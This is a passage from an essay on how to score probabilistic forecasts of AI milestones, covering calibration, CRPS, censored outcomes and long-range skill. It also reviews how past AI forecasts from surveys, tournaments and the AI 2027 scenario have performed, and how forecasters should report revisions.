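For a calibrated forecaster, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions, since outcomes should fall below her 10th percentile 10% of the time, below her 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. A histogram of the values should therefore be flat. The table gives the shares that forecasters with different faults would see, assuming bell curves:

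| Forecaster | Outcomes below her 10th percentile | Between 10th and 90th | Above her 90th | Shape of histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 80% | 10% | Flat |
| Ranges half as wide as they should be | 26% | 48% | 26% | U-shaped |
| Ranges twice as wide as they should be | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% | Humped |
| Right width, but a standard deviation too early | 1% | 60% | 39% | Rising to the right |

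The histogram is more informative than coverage because it can show how a forecaster's ranges need to change. The second and fourth forecasters both have 80% intervals with poor coverage, but the second should widen her ranges, while the fourth should move hers later. In public health, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) applies the histogram to two models that forecast influenza a week ahead and finds no obvious bias, though their ranges seem too wide.

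A histogram needs dozens of outcomes before its shape means much. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) points out that when outcomes are whole numbers, even ideal forecasts don't give evenly spread values. Questions that record only the year of arrival have this problem. A standard correction picks each outcome's value at random from the range of cumulative probability the forecast gave to that year.

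A flat histogram also doesn't mean the forecasts are useful. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) notes that this kind of calibration doesn't penalise vague forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does penalise them. It builds on the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the question "has the milestone arrived yet?" at every moment over time.

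Suppose a forecaster's probability that a milestone has arrived is 10% throughout 2027, 40% throughout 2028, 70% throughout 2029, 90% throughout 2030 and 100% after that. The milestone arrives at the start of 2029:

| Year | Her probability that it has arrived | Had it arrived? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| 2028 | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| 2029 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
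| 2030 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

Her CRPS is 0.27 years. Someone who had named the start of 2030 with certainty would score 1 year, because the CRPS for a single date is the size of the error. Researchers can therefore use the score to compare people who publish curves with people who publish only dates.

Taggart and colleagues show that calibrated forecasters can differ in accuracy. They simulated 10,000 products that fail after a random number of months, and invented forecasters who knew different amounts about each product. The least informed forecaster gave every product the same curve, which was correct for the products as a whole. Her histogram would be flat, and so would the best-informed honest forecaster's, but her average CRPS was 1.37 months, compared with 0.50 months for the best-informed forecaster (lower is better).

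If a forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, the CRPS needs a final date. Suppose her cumulative probability levels off at 80% and the milestone does arrive. Every later year then adds 0.2², or 0.04, and the total grows without limit. Stopping the sum at a date agreed in advance, such as 2100, prevents this and keeps the score proper for the forecast up to that date.

### Milestones that have not arrived

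AGI is a censored outcome, meaning we can observe only that it hasn't arrived yet. Scoring only the milestones that have been reached leaves out such outcomes and favours people who forecast early dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and a reviewer will score her in 2030 only if it has arrived. Her best strategy is to publish a curve that reaches 100% by 2030, because she won't be penalised if the milestone hasn't arrived.

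Taggart and colleagues demonstrated the effect with their simulated products. Two of the forecasters had the same information, but one used it correctly and the other always expected failure too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When the researchers scored only those products, the pessimistic forecaster did better, with an average CRPS of 0.24 against 0.32. The correct forecaster did better, with 0.23 against 0.28, when they scored all the products and stopped each sum at six months.

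Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, give a general principle: cut the forecast off in the same way as the data, then apply a proper score to what remains. For the logarithmic score, the rule is

- if the milestone arrived, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster gave to that date
- if it hasn't arrived, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that she gave to its not having arrived by now

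The second line treats every later date as a single outcome called "not yet". The ordinary logarithmic score is proper for the resulting set of outcomes, so this score is too. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) gives a short proof and also shows that several scores commonly used for survival data are not proper.

A milestone's failure to arrive usually provides little evidence, as with Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI. Suppose one forecaster gave a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by now and another gave it 5%. If it hasn't arrived, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36 to 1. (Gneiting and Raftery explain that the difference between two logarithmic scores is the logarithm of this ratio.) It would take ten independent questions like this, all without an arrival, to favour the second forecaster by 20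 to 1. If the milestone had arrived, that would have favoured the first forecaster by 0.30 / 0.05, or 6 to 1. A sceptic about AI can therefore build up a good record only slowly, and can lose much of it when a single milestone arrives.

Interval scores can also cope with a missing outcome. The reviewer replaces any endpoint later than today with today's date, and does the same with the outcome. Suppose it is the start of 2031, nothing has arrived, and the milestone then arrives at the start of 2032:

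| 80% interval | Score at the start of 2031 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2029 | 3 + 10 × 2 = 23 | 3 + 10 × 3 = 33 |
| 2028–2040 | 3 | 12 |
| 2035–2060 | 0 | 25 + 10 × 3 = 55 |

The forecaster with the latest range has the best score of the three in 2031 only because nothing has yet tested her range, and a year later she has the worst. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, two other forecasters swapped ranks in the same way when the cut-off moved from six months to twelve.

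No score can distinguish between two forecasters who assign the same probabilities to every arrival date up to today. If both gave AGI the same 5% chance of arriving by now, spread the same way over past dates, their scores are identical even if one has a median of 2032 and the other 2080. For the same reason, Taggart and colleagues prove that a mean arrival date has no proper score while outcomes are censored, because the mean depends on how far the unobserved tail extends.

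Jonkers and colleagues also assume that the date observation stops is unrelated to when the milestone would have arrived, given what the forecasters already knew. A review held every January meets this condition. If someone instead writes a review because a famous milestone has just arrived, the review's date depends on the result, which will make forecasts of early arrival look better than they should. Deleting a question because it has become awkward to judge can cause a similar bias.

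### Scoring a forecast over its life

People may rely on a published forecast until its author replaces it. If a reviewer scores only the last version, a forecaster can be wrong for years, correct herself just before the answer comes out, and still score well.

Take a two-year question on whether a milestone will arrive by the end of 2027, opened at the start of 2026. One forecaster gives it 10% for 21 months and then 90% for the last three. Another gives it 60% throughout. It arrives on the last day:

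| Forecaster | Brier score of last forecast | Average Brier score over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, then 90% | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 60% throughout | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Averaging scores over the life of the question means the early error still counts. The first forecaster was still right to change her mind, because her penalty was 0.81 for each month at 10% and almost zero for each month at 90%. The comparison is fair only if both people have a forecast in place on every scored day. Otherwise, someone who starts late avoids the period when the answer was hardest to predict.

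Questions that close as soon as the milestone arrives need another precaution. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in the first of two years and a 20% chance of arriving in the second, so an honest forecaster starts at 40%. If a website averages her yearly scores over the years that the question stayed open, her first forecast supplies the whole average when the milestone arrives in year one, but only half of it otherwise. Early arrivals then count double, and her best opening answer becomes

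(0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × ½) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) = 50%

The website can remove this incentive to exaggerate by dividing by the scheduled two years whatever happens.

Date forecasts work in much the same way. Suppose a forecaster gave a milestone a 30% chance of arriving during 2025 and then, at the start of 2026, gave it only a 5% chance of arriving that year. Her rival gave 5% in both years, and the milestone did not arrive in either. The forecaster's two forecasts together gave this outcome a probability of 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%, while her rival's gave it 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The ratio is 1.36 to 1 in the rival's favor, the same as at the end of 2025, so her revision kept her from falling further behind but did not make up for her earlier forecast.

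This method tests each forecast only until the next one replaces it, so someone who publishes every quarter is scored on predicting three months ahead, even if all her forecasts are about 2040. To learn how good her long-range forecasts are, a reviewer has to keep the old versions and score each one against the eventual outcome. Ten versions of one forecast still share a single outcome, so they provide much less evidence of her skill than forecasts on ten separate questions would.

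### From short-range questions to distant dates

Nearly all forecasts that anyone can score cover a few months or years, but many readers want to know about dates a decade or more away. People disagree about whether a good record on short-term forecasts is a reason to trust long-term ones.

Those who think good calibration on short-range questions is evidence of good calibration on long-range ones can argue that calibration is partly a general skill. Forecasters at any range have to judge how unsure they are and express that as a number, and practice on short-range questions should improve this. Habits do seem to carry over from one question to another, as Augenblick and Rabin found with excess movement. A forecast curve that extends to a distant date also includes probabilities for the next year or two, so part of it can be tested now. Ignoring short-range records would leave readers to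 choose between long-range forecasters by their credentials or eloquence, which seems worse. There is also a little direct evidence. Alexander mentions a study of 25-year forecasts as the "lone bright spot" in a field where researchers rarely wait that long, though he is unsure whether to trust it or expect it to generalise.

The main argument on the other side is that some errors are tiny over a year and enormous over fifteen. Suppose the logarithm of some AI capability grows at a steady rate, with random yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster allows for the shocks correctly but treats her estimate of the growth rate as exact, when its error has a standard deviation of 0.3 a year. After h years the shocks contribute h to the variance of the outcome. The error in the rate accumulates in one direction, so it contributes 0.09 × h². Her 80% intervals leave out this second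 part, and their true coverage falls with distance:

| Years ahead | True coverage of her 80% intervals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 15 | 60% |
| 30 | 49% |

At one year she is almost perfectly calibrated, and a reviewer would need well over two thousand independent questions to reliably tell 78% coverage from 80%. Her short-range record would be truly excellent but would not reveal the fault. These intervals are for the level of a capability at a given time, but a date she derived from the same model would have the same error.

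Long-range questions may also call for different methods. Alexander says the usual winning strategy is to start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly for the present. He reports a suspicion that in AI this does worse than reasoning from big ideas such as scaling laws, which is normally the losing strategy. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he says both have underestimated AI progress every year. If he is right about the cause, a forecaster's record on elections and exchange rates may not predict accuracy even on next year's AI questions, let alone distant ones. Ideally, he would test long-range skill by removing all knowledge of recent events from an AI system and asking it to forecast them, so that researchers could check the forecasts without waiting.

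The second side has the stronger argument for distant dates, but the table partly supports the first, since coverage at three years is only four points worse than at one. The numbers depend on the assumed error in the growth rate, but coverage will probably fall with distance whenever a forecaster is unsure of the trend. A bad record on short-term forecasts is still a strong reason to distrust longer ones, because someone who is overconfident about next year is probably overconfident about 2045 too. Someone with a good record on one-year AI questions has earned a fair amount of trust for a range that ends in 2029. For a range that ends in 2045, it matters more whether she has allowed for being wrong about the trend itself.

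## How AI forecasts have scored so far

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but some AI forecasts had much nearer deadlines that have now passed. Most published gradings test a median or a single probability, and few test ranges. AI's abilities and earnings have usually grown faster than forecasters expected, with some clear exceptions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants, whom the Forecasting Research Institute recruited, were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and other threats. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI outcomes that came about:

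| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The first three are benchmarks for language models, and all four outcomes depended on how fast such models improved. A superforecaster could therefore argue that they were one surprise rather than four. Even so, the chance of all four happening could be no higher than the chance of the least likely one, however closely the outcomes were linked. The superforecasters' forecasts therefore implied at most a 2.3% chance of all four, and the experts' at most 8.6%.

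Shared causes matter more when comparing the two groups. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios in the last column would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If they amount to a single outcome, the better guide is the typical ratio of 2.8 to 1, a fairly small advantage. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate.

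The superforecasters' low forecasts for AI did not come from general pessimism about technology, since both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Their median forecasts for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. One group expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the other expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

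Individual participants did much better than a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that don't happen, which many of the questions concerned. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

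The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on existential risk deserved more trust. They divided participants into quarters by short-range accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, although 38 questions measure skill too imprecisely to reveal a modest correlation. The tournament therefore doesn't currently show whether better forecasters are more or less worried. A further batch of questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, to which the experts gave 9% and the superforecasters 1%.

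### What forecasters expected of 2025

AI Digest's 2025 survey of 421 people is the best public test of AI forecasts over a single year. It includes both medians and ranges, since respondents could add an 80% interval to seven of their answers. Epoch AI compared the answers with the results:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
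| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
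| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were mostly accurate. The largest error was on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. The median for SWE-Bench Verified was too high.

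The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was close to correct, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so pooling the two groups cancelled much of the error.

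The revenue forecast was the most striking miss, but an outdated starting point explains some of the error. AI Digest told respondents that the companies' annualised revenue was $4.7 billion, which relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was about $16 billion, or 3.4 times the number respondents were shown. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given almost $22 billion, which removes about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The other half is due to revenue growing faster than forecast, by a factor of about 4.8 in a year.

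Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. If the medians are treated as one person's forecasts, their average Brier score is 0.26. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though the comparison covers only three questions.

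Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, even though her revenue forecast was far too low. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she predicted about $17 billion and was somewhat too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath. She notes that this is the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. She also expected public concern to rise more than it did.

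Respondents' long-range views again did little to predict their short-range accuracy. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### AI 2027 in its first year

*AI 2027* contained dozens of checkable claims about 2025. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded them that February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated how fast each quantity was moving relative to the scenario, where 1 means the scenario's pace and 0.5 means half that pace. Their overall figure was about 0.65. A preliminary analysis in July, with more data, raised it to about 0.75.

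The largest reported shortfall was on SWE-Bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, higher than the predicted $18 billion.

In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. If AI continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75% it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the true dates would be somewhat later than this calculation gives, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

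The overall figure depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75% and their median was 84%. The group prefers the first method. For time horizons, it is unclear which forecast to grade. They grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central trajectory of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group published, which contained an error. A reader who saw the published curve in 2025 would reasonably hold the group to it.

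These results don't test the authors' medians or ranges. The scenario followed a most likely year earlier than their medians, so progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace is unsurprising. It would count only modestly against someone whose median was 2027.

### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasters soon underestimated the pace of AI progress again, this time on METR's time horizons. In the LEAP survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

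The medians were low even compared with the trends of the time. Growing from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December means doubling about every 216 days. METR had estimated that 50% horizons were doubling every 131 days, and at that rate 1.5 hours would have grown to 5.8 hours over the same period.

The final answer will probably be higher still. METR's November chart gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a work week. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as Mythos Preview's did, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. That is double the experts' median, though it comes from a new suite of tasks. It is also close to 8 hours, a level the median expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. (The institute published only medians for these questions, so they don't test anyone's range.)

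Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore near the top of her 60% interval. One such result is compatible with good calibration, and she had expected METR to need new tasks. Her annualised revenue forecast for December, with a median of $110 billion and a 60% interval from $60 billion to $300 billion, will be a useful second test.

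### Whether the ranges were wide enough

The 2025 survey has the best data on ranges. Of the 906 valid 80% intervals in the table above, about 702 (77.5%) contained the outcome, which is surprisingly close to the intended 80%. Testing ranges can give a very different result from testing medians. The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, yet nearly a quarter of the ranges missed the outcome. The SWE-Bench median was seven points too high, but 87% of the ranges included the outcome.

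The 906 intervals share only seven outcomes, so they provide much less evidence than 906 independent forecasts would. If we treat the seven questions as a small sample, average coverage is about 77%, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 87%. That result is consistent with anything from moderate overconfidence to ranges that were slightly too wide. The real uncertainty is greater, because all seven outcomes come from the same year of AI progress.

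For each question, only 35% to 40% of respondents gave a valid interval, and they may have thought harder about their uncertainty than the rest. The coverage figure for OSWorld may also be out of date, because Epoch AI later revised the benchmark result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found much worse ranges, even before anyone knew the answers. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning security researcher, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, many of which called for a 90% interval. One asked what percentage of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. At most half of the ranges readers gave for that question could be right, whatever the result.

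To see how this is possible, suppose ten people answer such a question:

- four give 60% to 85%
- three give 88% to 95%
- three give 96% to 100%

No result lies in more than four of these ranges, so at least six people must be wrong. In general, a reviewer counts how many ranges contain each possible result. The highest count is the best score the group can achieve.

If no possible result falls within more than half of a group's 90% ranges, the group is overconfident whatever the outcome. For all the ranges to deserve their 90% label, they would have to contain the result 90% of the time on average under some probability distribution. But under any distribution, that average is at most 50%. Some individuals may still be well calibrated across many questions. As a group, Carlini's readers were far too confident on this one, and he reports the same overconfidence across all his questions.

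Carlini and AI Digest asked different people, so we can't be sure why the two groups' ranges differ so much in quality. One possible reason is that Carlini asked about results at least two years away, while AI Digest asked about the next twelve months, with a current score to start from.

### The milestones in the researcher surveys

Grace's surveys asked AI researchers about 32 specific tasks as well as human-level AI. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 answers as of 2023 and reached opposite verdicts on the two sets.

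The forecasts of the 352 researchers who answered in 2016 looked very accurate. By Alexander's count, their median dates were too late for six milestones and too early for six others. They predicted that AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that year correct. Only one milestone fell outside their ranges. They had been confident that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by the time Alexander checked, but it hadn't.

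Forecasts made in 2022 on the same questions did badly. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates, eight of them before the 10% date, and none arrived late. Alexander calls the forecast ranges 90% intervals, but they run from the 10% date to the 90% date, so they are 80% intervals.

Those counts exaggerate the contrast between the surveys. The earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late in 2023. The nine early arrivals also represent fewer than nine separate surprises. AI had already achieved three of them before the survey began, including a poker milestone from 2019, which shows that many researchers didn't know what AI could already do. ChatGPT achieved another five within months of the survey's end, and these are mostly evidence that researchers failed to foresee one product.

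Luck may also explain more of the 2016 survey's accuracy than it seems. Fifteen of its 32 median dates were 2026, exactly ten years ahead, which suggests that many respondents were choosing round numbers. Alexander thinks researchers tend to pick a number of years away that sounds reasonable whenever someone asks. This habit gives good results when AI happens to arrive on schedule and bad ones a few years later. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical milestone's date moved three years later. Researchers in 2022 were also poor at ranking the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order.

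Events since 2023 have made forecasts of distant dates look worse. In 2016, the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066. By 2022, it was 2037. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Cotra had predicted that by the end of 2026 AI probably still couldn't write a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. This was one of five predictions she made about what AI still couldn't do, and she expected four to be right.

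### A million forecasts and the opposite error

A team at Tel Aviv University led by the psychologist Michael Gilead conducted the largest study of forecasting accuracy, published in PNAS in October 2026. They compared 1,014,122 forecasts with outcomes, using ten years of data from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint that describes the same data, reports very good calibration. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because participants became better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

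The platforms were well calibrated overall, but their probabilities were too high for events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for events involving elections. On security questions, for example, events that the market priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time, according to Globes' interview with Gilead, *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*.

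Sport and economics supplied 80% of the questions, so combined results can hide errors on other subjects. If events given a 75% chance happened 75% of the time in sport and economics but 63% of the time in other subjects, the combined rate at the same 80/20 split would be 72.6%. A chart of all the forecasts would look well calibrated, even though the 75% forecasts on other subjects were 12 points too high.

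Technology is the closest of the study's twelve subjects to AI, but it covers far more than AI. The result therefore doesn't contradict the XPT, though it is a reason not to assume that forecasters always underestimate technology. The type of question may explain much of the difference. On benchmark questions, forecasters predict how high a score will be, and the score can be surprisingly high. Prediction-market traders typically bet on whether a particular event will happen by a deadline, and a product launch can miss the deadline even when the technology is improving quickly.

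Metaculus offers a more direct comparison, though an older and smaller one. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared Metaculus's forecasts with a formula based only on how often similar events had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 on the AI questions. Its AI forecasts were clearly useful, but less so than its other forecasts, possibly because the AI questions were harder.

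### How far the pattern can be trusted

The gradings are most consistent on revenue and the abilities of language models, where forecasts have more often been too low than too high. Forecasts have overestimated public concern and predicted some achievements too early, such as the SWE-Bench score in the scenario and AI's victory at Angry Birds. A general correction, such as moving every AI date two years earlier, would therefore make some forecasts worse.

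The choice of questions affects this pattern. Question writers like benchmarks on which AI still scores badly, because questions about nearly solved benchmarks are uninteresting. A score that starts at 2% can hardly fall but has plenty of room for a surprising rise. SWE-Bench Verified, by contrast, left little room for the outcome to exceed the median forecast of 88%. The score started at about 72% once o3's result was known, and all the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems.

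Scores also depend on who is forecasting. AI Digest's respondents mostly expected rapid progress, which may be why their benchmark medians were more accurate than the XPT's, so these two studies don't show that forecasters in general had learned from their errors. Cotra, Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for grading themselves in public, but not all forecasters publish their results, and those who did badly have less reason to.

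Several of the misses also have the same cause. The XPT, the 2022 researcher survey and ChatGPT's five milestones all concern the sudden improvement of language models after 2022, so they are better seen as one large surprise to several groups than as independent evidence of a bias. The revenue miss in 2025 and the time-horizon miss in 2026 are stronger evidence of a bias because they came after that surprise.

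Finally, some of the outcomes used to grade forecasts are uncertain. Alexander counts speech transcription and making a 3D model from a video as achieved when he grades the 2016 survey, but not when he grades the 2022 one. Without those two, the 2016 survey's forecasts would be too late on four milestones and too early on six, instead of six of each. The revision of OSWorld's score raised the median forecaster's error from 6 points to nearly 13. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so forecasters were partly predicting scores on a version of the test that didn't exist when they answered.

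A question can even become unanswerable. AI Digest had asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. The median forecast was 40%, and AI Digest left the question unscored. Counting it as a "no" would improve the average Brier score on the four risk ratings to 0.23, slightly better than forecasting 50% every time, while counting it as a "yes", on the view that the danger had grown regardless of what OpenAI tracked, would worsen the average to 0.28.

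## How to report a forecast that has moved

In January 2026 newspapers got the AI Futures Project's revision wrong largely because nobody had yet published its old and new forecasts side by side. A forecaster who announces a new date can prevent most such confusion by publishing four things with it:

- the full new probability distribution next to the old one, each with its date
- both distributions for the same milestone and under the same conditions
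- the probability that the old forecast gave to the evidence behind the change
- a breakdown of the change by cause

Forecasters can report a distribution simply, with five percentiles (the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th) and the probability of arrival by a fixed date. These let a reader compare ranges and measure movement. Forecasters should also keep the old version online, unedited. Lifland and colleagues did this well in November 2026 by linking to a page that shows Kokotajlo's August forecast as it stood. The AI Futures Project's January correction included a useful table, with separate rows for personal forecasts and model outputs, and separate columns for each milestone and statistic. If the project had published that table with the new model in December, reporters could have copied the right numbers from it.

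If the milestone has changed, the forecaster can estimate what she would have said about the new one a year ago, or she can keep forecasting the old one for a while. Continuing with the old one is more reliable, because people reconstruct their past beliefs badly. Lifland, for example, could not remember exactly why his median had moved in early 2024. A panel can do the equivalent by reporting the change among members who answered both times.

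Forecasters rarely publish the probability that their old forecast gave to the new evidence. The November update is an exception, reporting that the earlier forecast gave less than 4% to the speedup that METR's report implied. A forecast of an arrival date doesn't provide such a probability by itself, so each report should also include a few predictions that readers can check within a year. The forecaster has to choose these in advance, because if she follows ten unrelated indicators and afterwards reports only the most surprising, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have a result she had given a probability of 5% or less.

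### Splitting a four-year move

Suppose a forecaster publishes a median of January 2036 in January 2026, then changes it to January 2032 that December. Her milestone is an AI that completes software projects of a certain length, and she tracks the time horizon on a hypothetical test of messy real-world work. The horizon was 5 hours at the start of 2026. She counts the doublings needed to reach her target, then multiplies that number by the doubling time and by a correction for anything she expects to speed up or slow down the trend.

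| | January 2026 | December 2026 | Effect on the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition: doublings needed | 10 | 8 | × 0.8 |
| Model: correction to the trend | 1 | 1.25 | × 1.25 |
| Data: doubling time | 12 months | 7.2 months | × 0.6 |
| Median wait from January 2026 | 10 years | 6 years | × 0.6 |

She has switched to an easier milestone, and her model now allows for slower growth in computing power. The year's test results also showed faster progress than she expected. To find out how much each change contributed, she makes them one at a time and records how far the median moves at each step. But she can take the steps in six different orders (a minus sign means earlier):

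| Order of steps | Definition | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition, model, data | −2.0 years | +2.0 years | −4.0 years |
| Definition, data, model | −2.0 | +1.2 | −3.2 |
| Model, definition, data | −2.5 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Model, data, definition | −1.5 | +2.5 | −5.0 |
| Data, definition, model | −1.2 | +1.2 | −4.0 |
| Data, model, definition | −1.5 | +1.5 | −4.0 |

Every row adds up to −4 years, but the reduction attributed to the data ranges from 3.2 to 5 years. The new doubling time cuts the wait by 40%, so it removes more years when the wait is longer. The data therefore seem most important when the model correction has already lengthened the wait to 12.5 years, and least important when the easier definition has shortened it to 8.

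One solution is to average each input's contribution over all the orders, which is called the Shapley value in game theory. This gives about −1.8 years for the definition, +1.8 for the model and −4.0 for the data. Another is to report the multipliers, which are the same in any order here because the three inputs are multiplied together. Inputs to large simulations seldom combine this way, so the builders could publish the breakdown for one order and say how much it varies across the others.

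I would always put the definition first, though, since redefining a milestone is not a change of mind.

Her old inputs would have given January 2034 for the new milestone, so her view of it moved by two years. Her new inputs give mid-2033 for the old milestone, so her view of that one moved by two and a half years. Reporting a four-year change in a headline would overstate both shifts.

A breakdown should also have a line for how much the forecast moved because time passed without the milestone being reached. Here that shift is close to zero, because the January forecast gave almost no chance of arrival in 2026.

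The January forecast also gave an 80% interval of 8 to 18 months for the doubling time the year's tests would show. If her belief followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she had given about a 5% chance to 7.2 months or less. A single surprise of that size is only mild evidence against her, but readers should know about it.

### Whether the new range should be wider

If a larger revision leaves no overlap between the old and new 80% intervals, the old interval was probably too narrow. A consistent forecaster should give such a revision at most a 22% chance beforehand, and usually far less. It is harder to say whether she should widen the new interval.

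The main argument for widening is that the same person made both ranges, probably with the same habits. In physics, published ranges have often been too narrow. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined how often the value of a constant turned out to lie outside the 98% interval around a published estimate. This should happen 2% of the time, but it happened for 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

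The causes were often ordinary. The 2002 reprint of *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* mentions Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was off by three standard deviations because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. A forecaster who takes her doubling time from someone else's tests also risks inheriting an error.

Astronomers did even worse with the distance from the Earth to the Sun. *Statistics and the Question of Standards* (Stigler, 1996) reproduces 15 successive estimates from 1895 to 1961, each with its author's range. Every estimate after the first fell outside the previous estimate's range, and 11 of the 14 pairs of consecutive ranges don't overlap. Only two of the 15 ranges contain the modern value of about 92.956 million miles.

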